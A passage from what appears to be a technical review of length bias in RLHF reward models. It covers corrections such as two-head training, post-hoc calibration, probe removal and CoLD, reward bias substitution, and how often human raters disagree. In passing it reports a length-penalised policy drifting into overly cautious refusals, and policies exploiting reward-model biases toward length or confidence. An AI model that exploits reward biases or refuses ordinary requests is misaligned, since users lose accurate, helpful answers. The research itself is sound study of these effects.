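$$L = -\log \sigma(\Delta r_Q + \Delta r_L) + \lambda_L\Big(|\rho(r_Q, n)| - \rho(r_L, n)\Big) + \lambda_O\,|w_Q \cdot w_L|.$$

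Here $\rho$ is the correlation between a head's output and response length $n$ across a training batch, $w_Q$ and $w_L$ are the weights of the two heads, and the $\lambda$s set the strength of each added term. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, computed on the sum of the heads. The second is smallest when the quality head's output is uncorrelated with length and the length head's is perfectly correlated with it. If the quality head's correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.05 and the length head's rises from 0.6 to 0.95, this term falls from −0.1 to −0.9. The last term pushes the heads to use different features of the text. After training, the researchers discard the length head and train the policy on $r_Q$ alone.

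Chen and colleagues report that this nearly eliminated the correlation between reward and length. A single training run can look good just because its responses happen to be a favourable length, so they compared whole sets of policies by plotting judged quality against length. Aiming for zero correlation is a problem if better answers in the data really are longer, because the loss then penalises the quality head for reflecting that. Lamparth and colleagues report that, in the test by Bu and colleagues, using two heads did the same harm as balancing, including the higher failure rate where raters wanted the longer response.

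Reward can also depend on length along a curve even when their linear correlation is zero. Zhao, Cai and colleagues address this in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025). They first train an ordinary reward model, which has the length bias. A small second model then learns the curve that relates length to reward, and a final round of training uses that curve to remove the bias. They report a more even distribution of reward across lengths, shorter responses from the trained policies, and higher length-controlled win rates. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the curve for an uncorrected reward model flattens beyond about 100 tokens. Suppose the model adds 0.004 per token for the first 100 tokens and nothing after that. A 400-token response then gets a bonus of 0.4, but a linear penalty at the same rate would subtract 1.6.

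Cai, Zhu and colleagues treat length as something a user can ask for. Their method appears in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, a paper for the ICLR conference in 2026. They add length requirements to prompts and train the reward model to compare the same response under two prompts:

$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \mid y) = \sigma\left(r(x_1,y) - r(x_2,y)\right).$$

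For example, a 150-word response fits a prompt that allows 200 words better than one that allows 50. The response is the same for both prompts, so any fixed bonus for its length cancels, and the reward model has to relate the length to the request. Ordinary preference pairs never compare scores across prompts. Cai and colleagues report less length bias and better compliance with length instructions. When a prompt doesn't specify a length, the reward model must still rely on ordinary comparisons to judge how long the answer should be.

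### Subtracting length from a finished score

A linear penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the score for each token, and needs no change to the reward model. The table shows its effect on three invented answers to someone who asks whether cooked rice keeps in the fridge. Answer A is short and correct, answer B gives the same information with repetition, and answer C adds a warning about how soon to refrigerate the rice. The table also shows the result of subtracting the average score of other responses with the same length, which in this example is 0.9 at 50 tokens and 1.7 at 200.

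| Answer | Tokens | Original score | Minus 0.004 per token | Minus 0.01 per token | Minus the average at that length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, short | 50 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| B, padded | 200 | 1.5 | 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| C, with warning | 200 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The original scores rank the padded answer above the short one. The small penalty reverses that order and keeps the useful answer, the one with the warning, in first place, while the larger penalty ranks the short answer above it. Neither penalty changes the 0.6 gap between B and C, because they have the same length. If the reward model had scored the padded answer above the one with the warning, no correction based only on the number of tokens could have fixed their order.

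The last column follows *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, which Huang, Qiu and colleagues presented in 2025. Their method takes a reward model's scores for a large set of responses and estimates the average score at each length by locally weighted regression. For a given length, it fits a line to the responses of similar length, giving the nearest ones the most weight, and then reduces the influence of outliers. The corrected score is

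$$r^*(x,y) = r(x,y) - \gamma\,\hat c(n),$$

where $\hat c(n)$ is the estimated average at length $n$ and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. The method needs neither new labels nor retraining. Across 33 reward models, Huang and colleagues report an average gain of 3.11 points on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher.

This assumes that average true quality is the same at every length. If the long responses in the calibration set were mostly good, their average score might be 2.2 instead of 1.7. Answer C would then get −0.1 and fall below A, because the other long answers were good too.

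### Removing a direction inside the network

The reward model's last layer turns an internal list of numbers, $h$, into a score. *One Bias After Another* removes the part of $h$ that encodes length. The researchers collect $h$ for verbose and concise versions of correct answers, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. Scaled to length one, the difference is a direction $p$, which they call a probe. The corrected numbers are

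$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p.$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$, as is done for length, removes the component along $p$. If the last layer is linear with weights $w$, this subtracts $(p \cdot h)(w \cdot p)$ from the score. The amount depends on how strongly the network represents the text as verbose and on how the last layer uses that information, so the same operation can correct a bias in either direction. For example, if $p \cdot h$ is 2, the score falls by 1 when $w \cdot p$ is 0.5, because the model had been rewarding verbosity, and rises by 1 when $w \cdot p$ is −0.5, because the model had been penalising it.

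To test the correction, the researchers used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. For each problem, a Llama model wrote an incorrect answer (about 184 words on average), a correct one (about 171) and a verbose rewrite of the correct one (477). A reward model should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or verbose. The table shows how often each of five reward models preferred the correct answer before and after the correction. The last column gives the correlation between reward and length on RewardBench 2, a newer and broader benchmark than the maths problems used for the probe.

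| Reward model | Concise correct answer preferred | Verbose correct answer preferred | Correlation with length on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% to 45.8% | 83.7% to 46.6% | 0.61 to 0.07 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% to 81.9% | 56.2% to 75.5% | 0.37 to 0.44 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% to 75.3% | 67.7% to 69.8% | 0.27 to 0.31 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% to 84.5% | 71.0% to 81.4% | 0.30 to 0.31 |
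| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% to 78.9% | 67.5% to 75.9% | 0.47 to 0.50 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, strongly favoured verbose answers. Removing the probe ended that preference but left the model at about chance, because it already could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The four newer models, trained on data curated to remove the preference for length, had the opposite bias and often scored a concise wrong answer above a verbose right one. The correction closed much of the gap for three of them but made no significant difference for Skywork Llama 8B.

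Length seems to be a relatively simple signal in these networks. In the four newer models, a linear classifier could separate verbose from concise answers almost perfectly. After one direction was removed, the classifier did little better than chance on the AllenAI model, but it still worked fairly well on the smallest Skywork model, which apparently encodes length in several directions. When the researchers tried the same approach on reward models' tendency to favour agreement with the user, it reduced agreement with correct statements as well as incorrect ones.

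### A correlation that rose

For the AllenAI model, the correlation between reward and length on RewardBench 2 rose from 0.37 to 0.44. *One Bias After Another* interprets this as easing the earlier overcorrection, since the probe mainly raised the scores of responses longer than 2,000 characters. The maths results fit that interpretation. A positive correlation on a mixed benchmark also doesn't prove bias, because the better responses may be longer.

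However, the same model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 79.8% to 77.9%. The researchers count this as no worse than before because they had allowed a margin of 5 percentage points. They chose that margin to match the spread among the five best reward models on the leaderboard, so a model could pass the test and still drop several places.

The researchers also tested the correction in best-of-64 sampling, with a small Llama model writing the responses. They built new probes for general instructions from AlpacaEval, using the two longest and two shortest responses to each of 293 prompts. On 512 other prompts, an AI judge compared the responses picked with and without the correction. The length-controlled win rate of the corrected picks was between 51.5% and 54.4% for four of the reward models, but only 46.2% for AllenAI's. That model had slightly favoured shorter responses to these prompts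 before the correction, so that preference may have been partly justified.

On GSM8K, average accuracy in best-of-64 sampling rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of this gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. The correction made the other four models less sensitive to length but changed their accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

### Right on average, wrong for each prompt

The same experiment tested Huang and colleagues' calibration. *One Bias After Another* and *Reward Bias Substitution* both report it, but they share authors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

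On AlpacaEval, the calibration worked as designed over all prompts together, reducing the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-64 sampling compares only responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the average size rose from 0.103 to 0.116. Three Skywork models that had favoured longer responses now favoured shorter ones. On GSM8K, all five models favoured longer responses after calibration, and the average size rose from 0.076 to 0.096. Accuracy with the AllenAI model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

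Differences between questions can produce this pattern. Suppose easy questions get short answers with scores near 2 and hard questions get long answers with scores near 0, but for any single question, the longer answer scores slightly higher. Across all the answers, longer ones tend to score lower, so the calibration raises their scores. This strengthens the existing bias toward longer answers within each question. Something like this may have happened on GSM8K.

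The test ran the calibration only at $\gamma = 1$, while Huang and colleagues had found their best RewardBench result near 1.4. Tuning $\gamma$ might improve the outcome, but it would not remove the mismatch, because a single curve for all prompts does not adjust for the length of answer each prompt needs. Reinforcement learning has the same requirement as best-of-64 sampling, since the policy also chooses among responses to one prompt.

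### When optimisation moves to another bias

A length correction can also work as intended and still make the policy worse. Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing one bias can redirect optimisation to another, which they call reward bias substitution. Reward models have several biases at once, and these tend to be related. *One Bias After Another* found, for example, that when a correct answer included an expression of uncertainty, reward models preferred it to an incorrect one less often, by 22.6 percentage points on average. A length penalty discourages hedging because hedging takes extra words. If the reward model also scores confident answers higher, the penalty and the reward model both push the policy to drop its qualifications.

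Their simplest mathematical case shows how this happens. Describe each response by a few features, such as length and confidence, and suppose that in the starting policy's responses these have a normal distribution with mean zero and covariances $\Sigma$. Let the reward be $c_1$ times length plus $c_2$ times confidence. With a KL penalty of size $\beta$, the best policy has the same covariances and its mean moves to $\Sigma c/\beta$. If a correction sets the length coefficient $c_1$ to zero, average confidence changes by

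$$-\frac{\Sigma_{21}\,c_1}{\beta},$$

where $\Sigma_{21}$ is the covariance of confidence with length. If longer responses are less confident, with $\Sigma_{21} = -0.2$, and $c_1$ is 0.4 and $\beta$ is 0.5, average confidence rises by 0.16. The correction never touched the reward for confidence. The old bonus for length had been holding confidence down.

The size and direction of the change depend on the starting policy. Lamparth and colleagues use this to prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can establish that a correction worked. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction, test responses and true quality scores, but different starting policies. Any score computed from the test responses is therefore the same in all four. But after training, one policy has improved without side effects, one has improved while another bias grew, one has traded one bias for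 another without improving, and one has become worse.

To look for the effect in practice, they trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback, using Skywork Llama 8B as the reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens and ran each setting four times, for 600 steps. They tested the policies on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and on TriviaQA, which requires written answers to trivia questions. On TriviaQA they also asked how confident the model was in its answer.

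| Measure | Starting model | No penalty | 4 per 100 tokens | 8 per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. With the larger penalty, the policy wrote shorter responses, gave far fewer correct answers and was slightly more confident. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were correct. None of this happened in runs without the penalty, which is good evidence that the penalty, not reinforcement learning in general, caused the damage. Someone who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have judged the correction a success.

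The evidence that optimisation moved to confidence is weaker. Stated confidence rose by 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the increase in calibration error comes from the drop in accuracy. The researchers did not test whether confidence had more influence on the reward model's scores for the trained policy's responses, and they did not measure refusals. Their definition of substitution requires only that another bias changes while true quality does not improve, so this result would meet it even if the rise in confidence was incidental. The experiment also covers only one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts.

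They cite another case in which a PPO policy with a length penalty kept declining late in training, as judged by GPT-4. The researchers who ran that experiment attributed the remaining problem to overly cautious refusals. If they were right, the side effect was nearly the opposite, more caution instead of more confidence. But they gave only examples and did not compare the number of refusals with that of an unpenalised policy.

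Length may also be linked to flattery. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts about disputes in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after adjustment for the model and the post. A preference for short responses could therefore favour endorsement. However, in their training experiment, policies trained with a length penalty did not abandon correct answers under user pressure significantly more often than those trained without one.

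### Testing the trained policy

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing how a corrected reward model affects a policy. A developer can use the corrected scores in best-of-N sampling or a short reinforcement learning run, then measure the responses' quality, length, confidence and flattery. An independent judge should assess quality, because a judge that follows the reward model's criteria can make the same errors. They recommend repeating the test with at least two starting policies from different model families.

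They also ask developers to report how widely the scores vary before and after the correction. A correction that halves every score has the same effect as doubling the KL penalty. Tests that check only which response scores higher cannot detect this, because halving the scores does not change their order.

If quality falls, the developer can try applying only part of the correction, for example a quarter, half and three quarters of it. If any of these settings improves on the uncorrected reward, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction has probably removed information about quality that length provided.

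A survey of 30 earlier works on reducing bias found none that reported enough to rule out substitution. Five showed quality falling in at least one setting. Another twelve showed that the trained policy improved, but they did not track a stated set of other biases. The missing measurements leave those results uncertain, but they don't show that the methods failed. Even the full set of checks can rule out substitution only among the measured features.

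### Step-by-step mathematics

Length bias can be tested in mathematics, where correctness doesn't depend on a reader's taste. A process reward model scores each step of a solution from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be correct. It learns from steps labelled right or wrong, so it doesn't need preference pairs for training. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that these models also favour length. The score rose when the researchers duplicated text within a step or had a language model reword the step at greater length, keeping the logic the same.

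Their correction combines a per-token charge with a second network that estimates the bias. For a step $x$ of $n$ tokens, the corrected score is

$$r^*(x) = r(x)\,\sigma(b(x)) - c\,\sigma(b(x)) - \alpha n.$$

Here $r$ is the process reward model's score and $b$ is the bias estimator's output, with noise added to its input as in Shen and colleagues' method. The constants $c$ and $\alpha$ set the strength of the two subtractions. The networks train together on a loss with three terms, which discourage correlation between $r$ and length, encourage correlation between $b$ and length, and keep the product $r\,\sigma(b)$ close to the correctness labels.

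The first two terms combine to $(r - c)\,\sigma(b)$, so a larger $b$ raises the result for a step whose score is above $c$. The loss squares the correlation between $b$ and length, so $b$ may rise or fall as steps get longer. Only the last term, the per-token penalty, is certain to penalize length.

To test the method, Zheng and colleagues had a policy write 16 solutions per problem. They gave each solution the score of its lowest-scoring step and took the highest-scoring solution as the answer. The results below are for Llama 3 70B's solutions to the harder problems in MATH500 and to GSM-Plus, a varied set of school math problems. The middle rows apply corrections first developed for chat.

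| Correction | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 length | GSM-Plus accuracy | GSM-Plus length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | 556 | 71.0% | 325 |
| Linear penalty | 44.8% | 495 | 71.5% | 300 |
| Bias expert (Shen and colleagues) | 45.8% | 436 | 72.5% | 303 |
| Local regression (Huang and colleagues) | 39.0% | 591 | 69.6% | 300 |
| CoLD | 49.2% | 313 | 73.8% | 203 |

CoLD selected much shorter solutions, and more of them were correct. With two weaker policies, it again selected shorter solutions, but accuracy on MATH500 improved by only 0.2 and 1.0 points. Shen and colleagues' method reduced accuracy by about 2 points for those two policies on the same problems. Local regression made results worse with all three policies on both sets of problems, which fits its poor results within prompts in the best-of-64 experiment.

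Without its per-token length penalty, CoLD still reached 48.2% accuracy on MATH500, but the average length rose from 313 to 495. Joint training therefore accounts for most of the accuracy, and the penalty for most of the shortening. Zheng and colleagues warn that using a penalty alone can remove useful steps and reduce accuracy. Their evidence that it reduces accuracy is uncertain, because the paper reports accuracy on MATH500 with the penalty alone as both 44.8% and 43.2%, and only the lower figure is below the result with no correction.

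A small maths model trained with GRPO using CoLD's scores became more accurate and wrote shorter solutions. This result addresses part of the concern about substitution, because checking the final answers measures the trained policy's quality directly. It doesn't show whether the same correction would make a chat policy more confident or less helpful.

### Cost, assumptions and human checks

The methods that need the least compute work on a finished reward model, but they also have the least information for telling useful length from padding. Methods that change the training can use the raters' choices to make that distinction, but they require fitting the reward model again.

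| Method | What it requires | What it assumes about length and quality |
|---|---|---|
| Length balancing | Fewer pairs, and training on what remains | Longer responses deserve to win no more often than shorter ones |
| Constructed pairs | Generating new responses and training on them | Rewriting can change length and content separately |
| Bias expert | A second network during training | Noise hides the content but not the length |
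| Two heads | One more output and two added loss terms | Quality has no linear correlation with length |
| Fitted curve | A small second model and further training | The average link between length and reward is mostly bias |
| Response-conditioned training | Prompts with length requirements, and training on them | The right length depends on what the prompt requests |
| Linear penalty | One number to choose | Every extra token deserves the same charge |
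| Local regression | Scores for a large set of responses | Average quality is the same at every length |
| Probe removal | Verbose and concise examples, and access to the network's internals | One direction encodes length and little that matters for quality |
| CoLD | A bias estimator, preferably trained with the reward model | A step's correctness does not depend on its length |

Several of these assumptions conflict with what raters want. Assuming that length and quality are unrelated is reasonable for two versions of the same solution, but not for a varied set of questions. Response-conditioned training makes the weakest assumption, though it gives direct guidance only when a prompt states a length. A probe can in principle separate verbosity from useful detail, but only if the examples used to define it also distinguish the two.

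People checked few of these gains directly. Chen and colleagues had a small group of students compare responses from *ODIN*'s policies with those from other policies. Huang and colleagues compared their corrected rankings of language models with rankings based on human votes, which can also favour length. The best-of-64 experiment relied on an AI judge and correct answers to maths problems. Lamparth and colleagues' training experiment used answer keys, and they used a language model to check whether each trivia answer matched.

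For mathematics and trivia, an answer key is a better check than a rater's impression. But an answer key can't be used to judge whether the shorter of two responses to a request for advice was more helpful. Judging that requires raters who have time to read both responses and know enough to notice what the shorter one left out, and they may still disagree about whether the omission mattered.

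## How much raters disagree about text, and why

The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which two raters choose the same response. People who guess agree 50% of the time when there are two responses and 25% of the time when there are four, so an agreement rate means little without its chance level. Kappa, a standard correction, measures how far raters get from chance towards full agreement. For an agreement rate $a$ and a chance level $c$,

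$$\kappa = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}.$$

Guessing gives a kappa of 0 and perfect agreement gives 1.

### Agreement rates for text

Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their questions to five raters each, and two of the researchers also answered a sample of 100 of these. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one judgment per comparison, but 10% to 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues had three raters judge each of 1,000 pairs of chat responses from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness data. Krippendorff's alpha, a close relative of kappa, was 0.25, which corresponds to about 62% agreement if raters choose each side equally often. They also cite Bai and colleagues' figure of 63% for agreement with their raters. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people chose the more persuasive of two arguments.

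Each cell in the table gives the agreement rate, with kappa in brackets.

| Work | Task | Chance | Two raters | Rater and researcher | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Happiest of four continuations | 25% | 38% (0.17) | 44% (0.25) | 62% (0.49) |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Best of four summaries | 25% | 46% (0.28) | 38% (0.17) | 61% (0.48) |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Better of two summaries | 50% | 72% (0.44) | 77% (0.54) | 73% (0.46) |
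| Bai and colleagues | Better of two chat responses | 50% | | 63% (0.26) | |
| de Langis and colleagues | Better of two chat responses | 50% | about 62% (0.25) | | |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | More persuasive of two arguments | 50% | 56% (0.12) | | |

The researchers' agreement rates of 61% and 73% are nearly the same after correcting for chance. The researchers had designed the tasks, so unfamiliarity with the instructions can't explain their disagreements.

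On the happy continuations, Ziegler and colleagues' raters agreed more often with a researcher than with each other, as one would expect if they were simply more careless than the researchers. On summaries, they agreed more often with each other. The raters may have shared a standard that the researchers did not, such as the liking for copied sentences that Ziegler and colleagues suspected. The reversal could also be chance, since the rates that involve researchers have margins of error of about 5 points. The table follows the paper's appendix, which gives 38% and 46% as agreement between raters, but the main text gives them as agreement between researchers and raters.

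Agreement depends on the pairs being compared as well as on the raters. Stiennon and colleagues' figures of 77% and 73% come from pairs of summaries by one small model. Across all the training data, raters agreed with researchers about 73% of the time. Agreement was about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons, between two summaries from the same trained policy, and about 85% for the most proficient raters on the easiest, between a model's summary and the poster's own. One dataset can therefore have a higher agreement rate than another only because its pairs are easier.

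Researchers who had discussed the comparisons agreed about 95% of the time. Discussion can reveal a fact that one person overlooked, but it can also lead one person to adopt the other's priorities, so the rise from 73% to 95% doesn't show that the original disagreements were mistakes.

Measured disagreement also depends on how ties are counted. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people compared research proposals and could call a tie. They gave the same answer 44% of the time and preferred opposite proposals 10% of the time. In most of the remaining cases, one person had a preference and the other called a tie. Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons where either person was indifferent, so their rates count only opposite choices as disagreement.

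### What an agreement rate of 72% implies

Suppose that every comparison is equally hard, and that each rater independently gives the commoner answer with probability $p$. Two raters agree when both give the commoner answer or both give the rarer one. An agreement rate of 72% then means

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.72, \qquad p \approx 0.83.$$

Each rater gives the commoner answer 83% of the time. A majority of three raters gives it with probability

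$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) \approx 0.92,$$

and this majority should match a fourth person's choice

$$0.92 \times 0.83 + 0.08 \times 0.17 \approx 0.78$$

of the time. Stiennon and colleagues found that a majority of three raters matched the researchers 77% of the time, up from 72% for a single rater. They compared the majority with researchers, not with a fourth rater, but single raters had matched the researchers and each other equally often.

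The increase from 72% to 77% suggests that on many of the disputed comparisons, raters chose one answer more often than the other. If 44% of the comparisons had been so clear that everyone agreed, and raters had chosen at random on the other 56%, two raters would still have agreed 72% of the time. But a majority of three would also have matched a fourth person only 72% of the time, because extra votes don't help when everyone is guessing. Stiennon and colleagues give no margin of error for the 77%, and it covers only the comparisons that enough raters had shared.

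Rater disagreement also limits how well a reward model can do. By this calculation, a model that always predicted the more common answer would match an individual rater's label only 83% of the time.

The reason 17% of the answers differ from the rest can't be determined from the agreement rate alone. In one hypothetical group, everyone wants the same kind of response, but each person picks the wrong one 17% of the time. In another, nobody makes mistakes, but a fixed 17% of the people want the opposite of what the others want. In both groups, two people drawn at random agree 72% of the time, and a majority of three matches a fourth person 78% of the time. Collecting more votes corrects mistakes in the first group but makes the minority more certain to lose in the second.

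A researcher can tell the two groups apart by asking the same people again. If errors on the two occasions are independent, people in the first group repeat their choice 72% of the time, while people in the second always do.

### Asking the same person twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test of how often raters repeat their own choices. Participants compared two answers to questions they had previously put to ChatGPT, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons in total, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

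If the participants' wishes stayed the same and their errors were independent, a rate of 68% would imply errors in 20% of answers, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. That much inconsistency could by itself produce about as much disagreement as Stiennon and colleagues found between raters. But the two tasks are different, so the 68% doesn't measure how much of the disagreement over summaries was error.

The sample is also small. Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the standard error would be about 5 points overall and about 9 for the "slightly better" group. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the 24 changed answers may have been weaker preferences rather than reversals.

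People may be more consistent when they describe responses than when they choose between them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then scored some pairs again later in reversed order. They gave the same score in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. Repeating an exact score on a five-point scale is harder than choosing the same response twice, but 24 cases are too few for a firm comparison.

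High self-agreement does not rule out error, because a rater who misunderstands the instructions in the same way both times will look perfectly consistent.

### Several qualities and one choice

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, traces disagreement to the data, the task and the rater, and separates systematic from random variation. These sources interact; for example, an ambiguous question leaves more room for differences in taste.

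For summaries, Ziegler and colleagues blamed much of the difficulty on the task. A rater may be able to tell whether a summary is accurate, grammatical or complete, but usually has to choose among summaries that each fail in some way. Suppose two raters read two summaries carefully and agree that summary A deserves 6 out of 7 for accuracy and 4 for coverage, while summary B deserves 4 and 7. The first rater gives accuracy 70% of the weight, scores A at 5.4 and B at 4.9, and chooses A. The second weights the two qualities equally, scores A at 5.0 and B at 5.5, and chooses B. Stiennon and colleagues told their raters that there were no firm rules for trading one quality off against another.

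More votes would average out some of this variation, but Ziegler and colleagues thought it better to ask a less ambiguous question, such as asking raters to describe a problem with a summary or suggest a correction. Two raters might name different problems but agree that both were real. Careless raters would also be easier to spot, because a made-up problem is easier to recognise than an unusual choice.

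### Unclear prompts, taste and refusals

In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied disagreements in two datasets built mostly from real users' requests. MultiPref has 10,000 preference pairs with four raters each. HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored each response from 1 to 5. They counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred different responses, unless every rater reported a tie or only a slight preference. By this measure, 39% of pairs diverged in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who found it significantly better.

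These percentages are not comparable with the rate at which two raters disagree, because more raters have more chances to differ. If each rater gave the more common answer 83% of the time, a group of four would have some disagreement on 52% of pairs.

Zhang and colleagues listed ten causes of disagreement, based on 100 diverging pairs from each dataset. Several causes can apply to one pair, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

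| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | A request to pretend to be a database server | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | Whether a gold or silver necklace is a better gift, answered in 356 or 53 words | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A comparison of two styles of hot pot, as a list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | A recipe for beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
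| Technical level | An explanation of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically | 16% | 0% |
| Limits of the model's ability | A garbled sum that one response declined to work out | 4% | 4% |
| Answering or refusing | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two ways of refusing | A question with a false premise about an ethnic group | 20% | 0% |
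| Errors | A mathematical question about finding a generator | 14% | 24% |

In the database example, one response described itself as a reliable server, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for instructions. Either could be what the user wanted. The user would know which, but a rater has to guess.

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Raters as a group often favour longer responses, but Zhang and colleagues found that individuals frequently want different amounts of detail. An average preference for longer responses can therefore hide the raters who prefer shorter ones.

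Disagreements over safety and refusal style were common in MultiPref but absent from the HelpSteer2 sample. The causes of disagreement depend on what people ask, so the share due to each cause in one dataset doesn't generalize to text as a whole.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than mistakes. The relatively small share of errors supports this, but the evidence is indirect. The researchers assigned the causes by reading the examples, and they also disagreed with each other. When three of them labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, kappa for agreement on the full set of causes was 0.59 and 0.58. Many pairs differ in length, including pairs on which raters agree, so a difference in length doesn't prove that length caused a disagreement. The list of causes also doesn't show whether a rater who chose the shorter response would choose it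 again the next day.

### Differences between people

Stiennon and colleagues surveyed 21 of their raters, of whom 45% were American, 30% were Filipino and none was 60 or older. Agreement within such a group doesn't show how people outside it would choose.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers a much broader group of raters. It links 8,011 conversations with 21 language models to profiles of 1,500 participants born in 75 countries. Participants chose their own topics, including some that people in their community would disagree about. They rated responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the researchers gave them no definition of a good response.

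Before the conversations, participants scored the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Most agreed that responses should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average scores between 86 and 89 and standard deviations of 14 to 16. They disagreed much more about how important it is for a model to reflect their values, with an average of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. Kirk and colleagues say these scores nearly followed a normal distribution, which would put about a third of participants below 28 or above 80.

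The survey answers correlated only weakly with the qualities participants said had mattered when they chose a response. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversation, the models or the design of the task may have weakened the correlation. Whatever the reason, what people say matters to them in general is a poor guide to what they will reward in a particular conversation.

PRISM can't be used to calculate an agreement rate like those for summaries, because participants wrote their own prompts and two people rarely judged the same response. People may also use the slider differently. The researchers told the models to write no more than 50 words, partly to stop length from affecting the ratings. This limit removes the most common cause of disagreement in Zhang and colleagues' list.

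The participants were all English-speaking crowdworkers and still disproportionately White, Western and educated. Their backgrounds had some effect on what they discussed, but people from varied backgrounds contributed to every topic.

### Haste and confident wording

De Langis and colleagues recorded how raters read by blurring the prompt and both responses, so that raters had to move the mouse over the words to reveal them. Raters seldom skipped words near the start of a response but skipped more towards the end, especially in the response they rejected. This may be a sensible way to save time if the start is already bad, but it also means a useful warning or a serious mistake in the last paragraph may not affect the choice.

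Careless reading doesn't explain most of the disagreement in this study. Raters who disagreed read about the same share of the words as raters who agreed (57% versus 58%). They also read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word versus 315) and went back and forth between the responses more often. De Langis and colleagues interpret these patterns as signs of uncertainty. A difficult pair could make people both hesitate and disagree. The blurred text made reading less natural, and some raters complained that it slowed them down.

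Raters can also agree because they make the same mistake. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of raters score the overall quality of responses and another mark specific errors. Refusals lowered the quality score the most, much more than factual errors or misstatements of the request.

The researchers then told language models to answer either with authority or with caution and uncertainty, and hid these instructions from the raters. For comparison, the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Raters missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the response was assertive. They also reported more factual errors in the cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious responses. The cautious responses tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims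 that could be wrong.

Perceived assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68. Raters may reward confidence, or better answers may sound more confident, and Hosking and colleagues say they could not determine the direction. The experiment with hidden instructions is stronger evidence about the missed errors, but the researchers knew what they were testing when they made the reference judgments, and they acknowledge that these were not strictly unbiased.

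In the first experiment, raters agreed less about factual errors than about any other category, with a chance-corrected agreement score of 0.64, against 0.94 for refusals. Truth is not a matter of taste, but checking a statement takes effort that some raters make and others don't. If most raters trust a confident tone, two of them can choose the same wrong answer, which raises the agreement rate. They may disagree only when one of them checks the facts.

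### Answers that may express no preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that researchers have worked on how to combine raters' answers without first checking whether the answers are preferences. They draw on decades of survey research. In 1964, Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated on several issues. Some people apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative. Other people form a preference while answering, so the wording of a question can affect it. For example, a treatment seems better when it is described as having a 90% survival rate than when it is described as having a 10% mortality rate.

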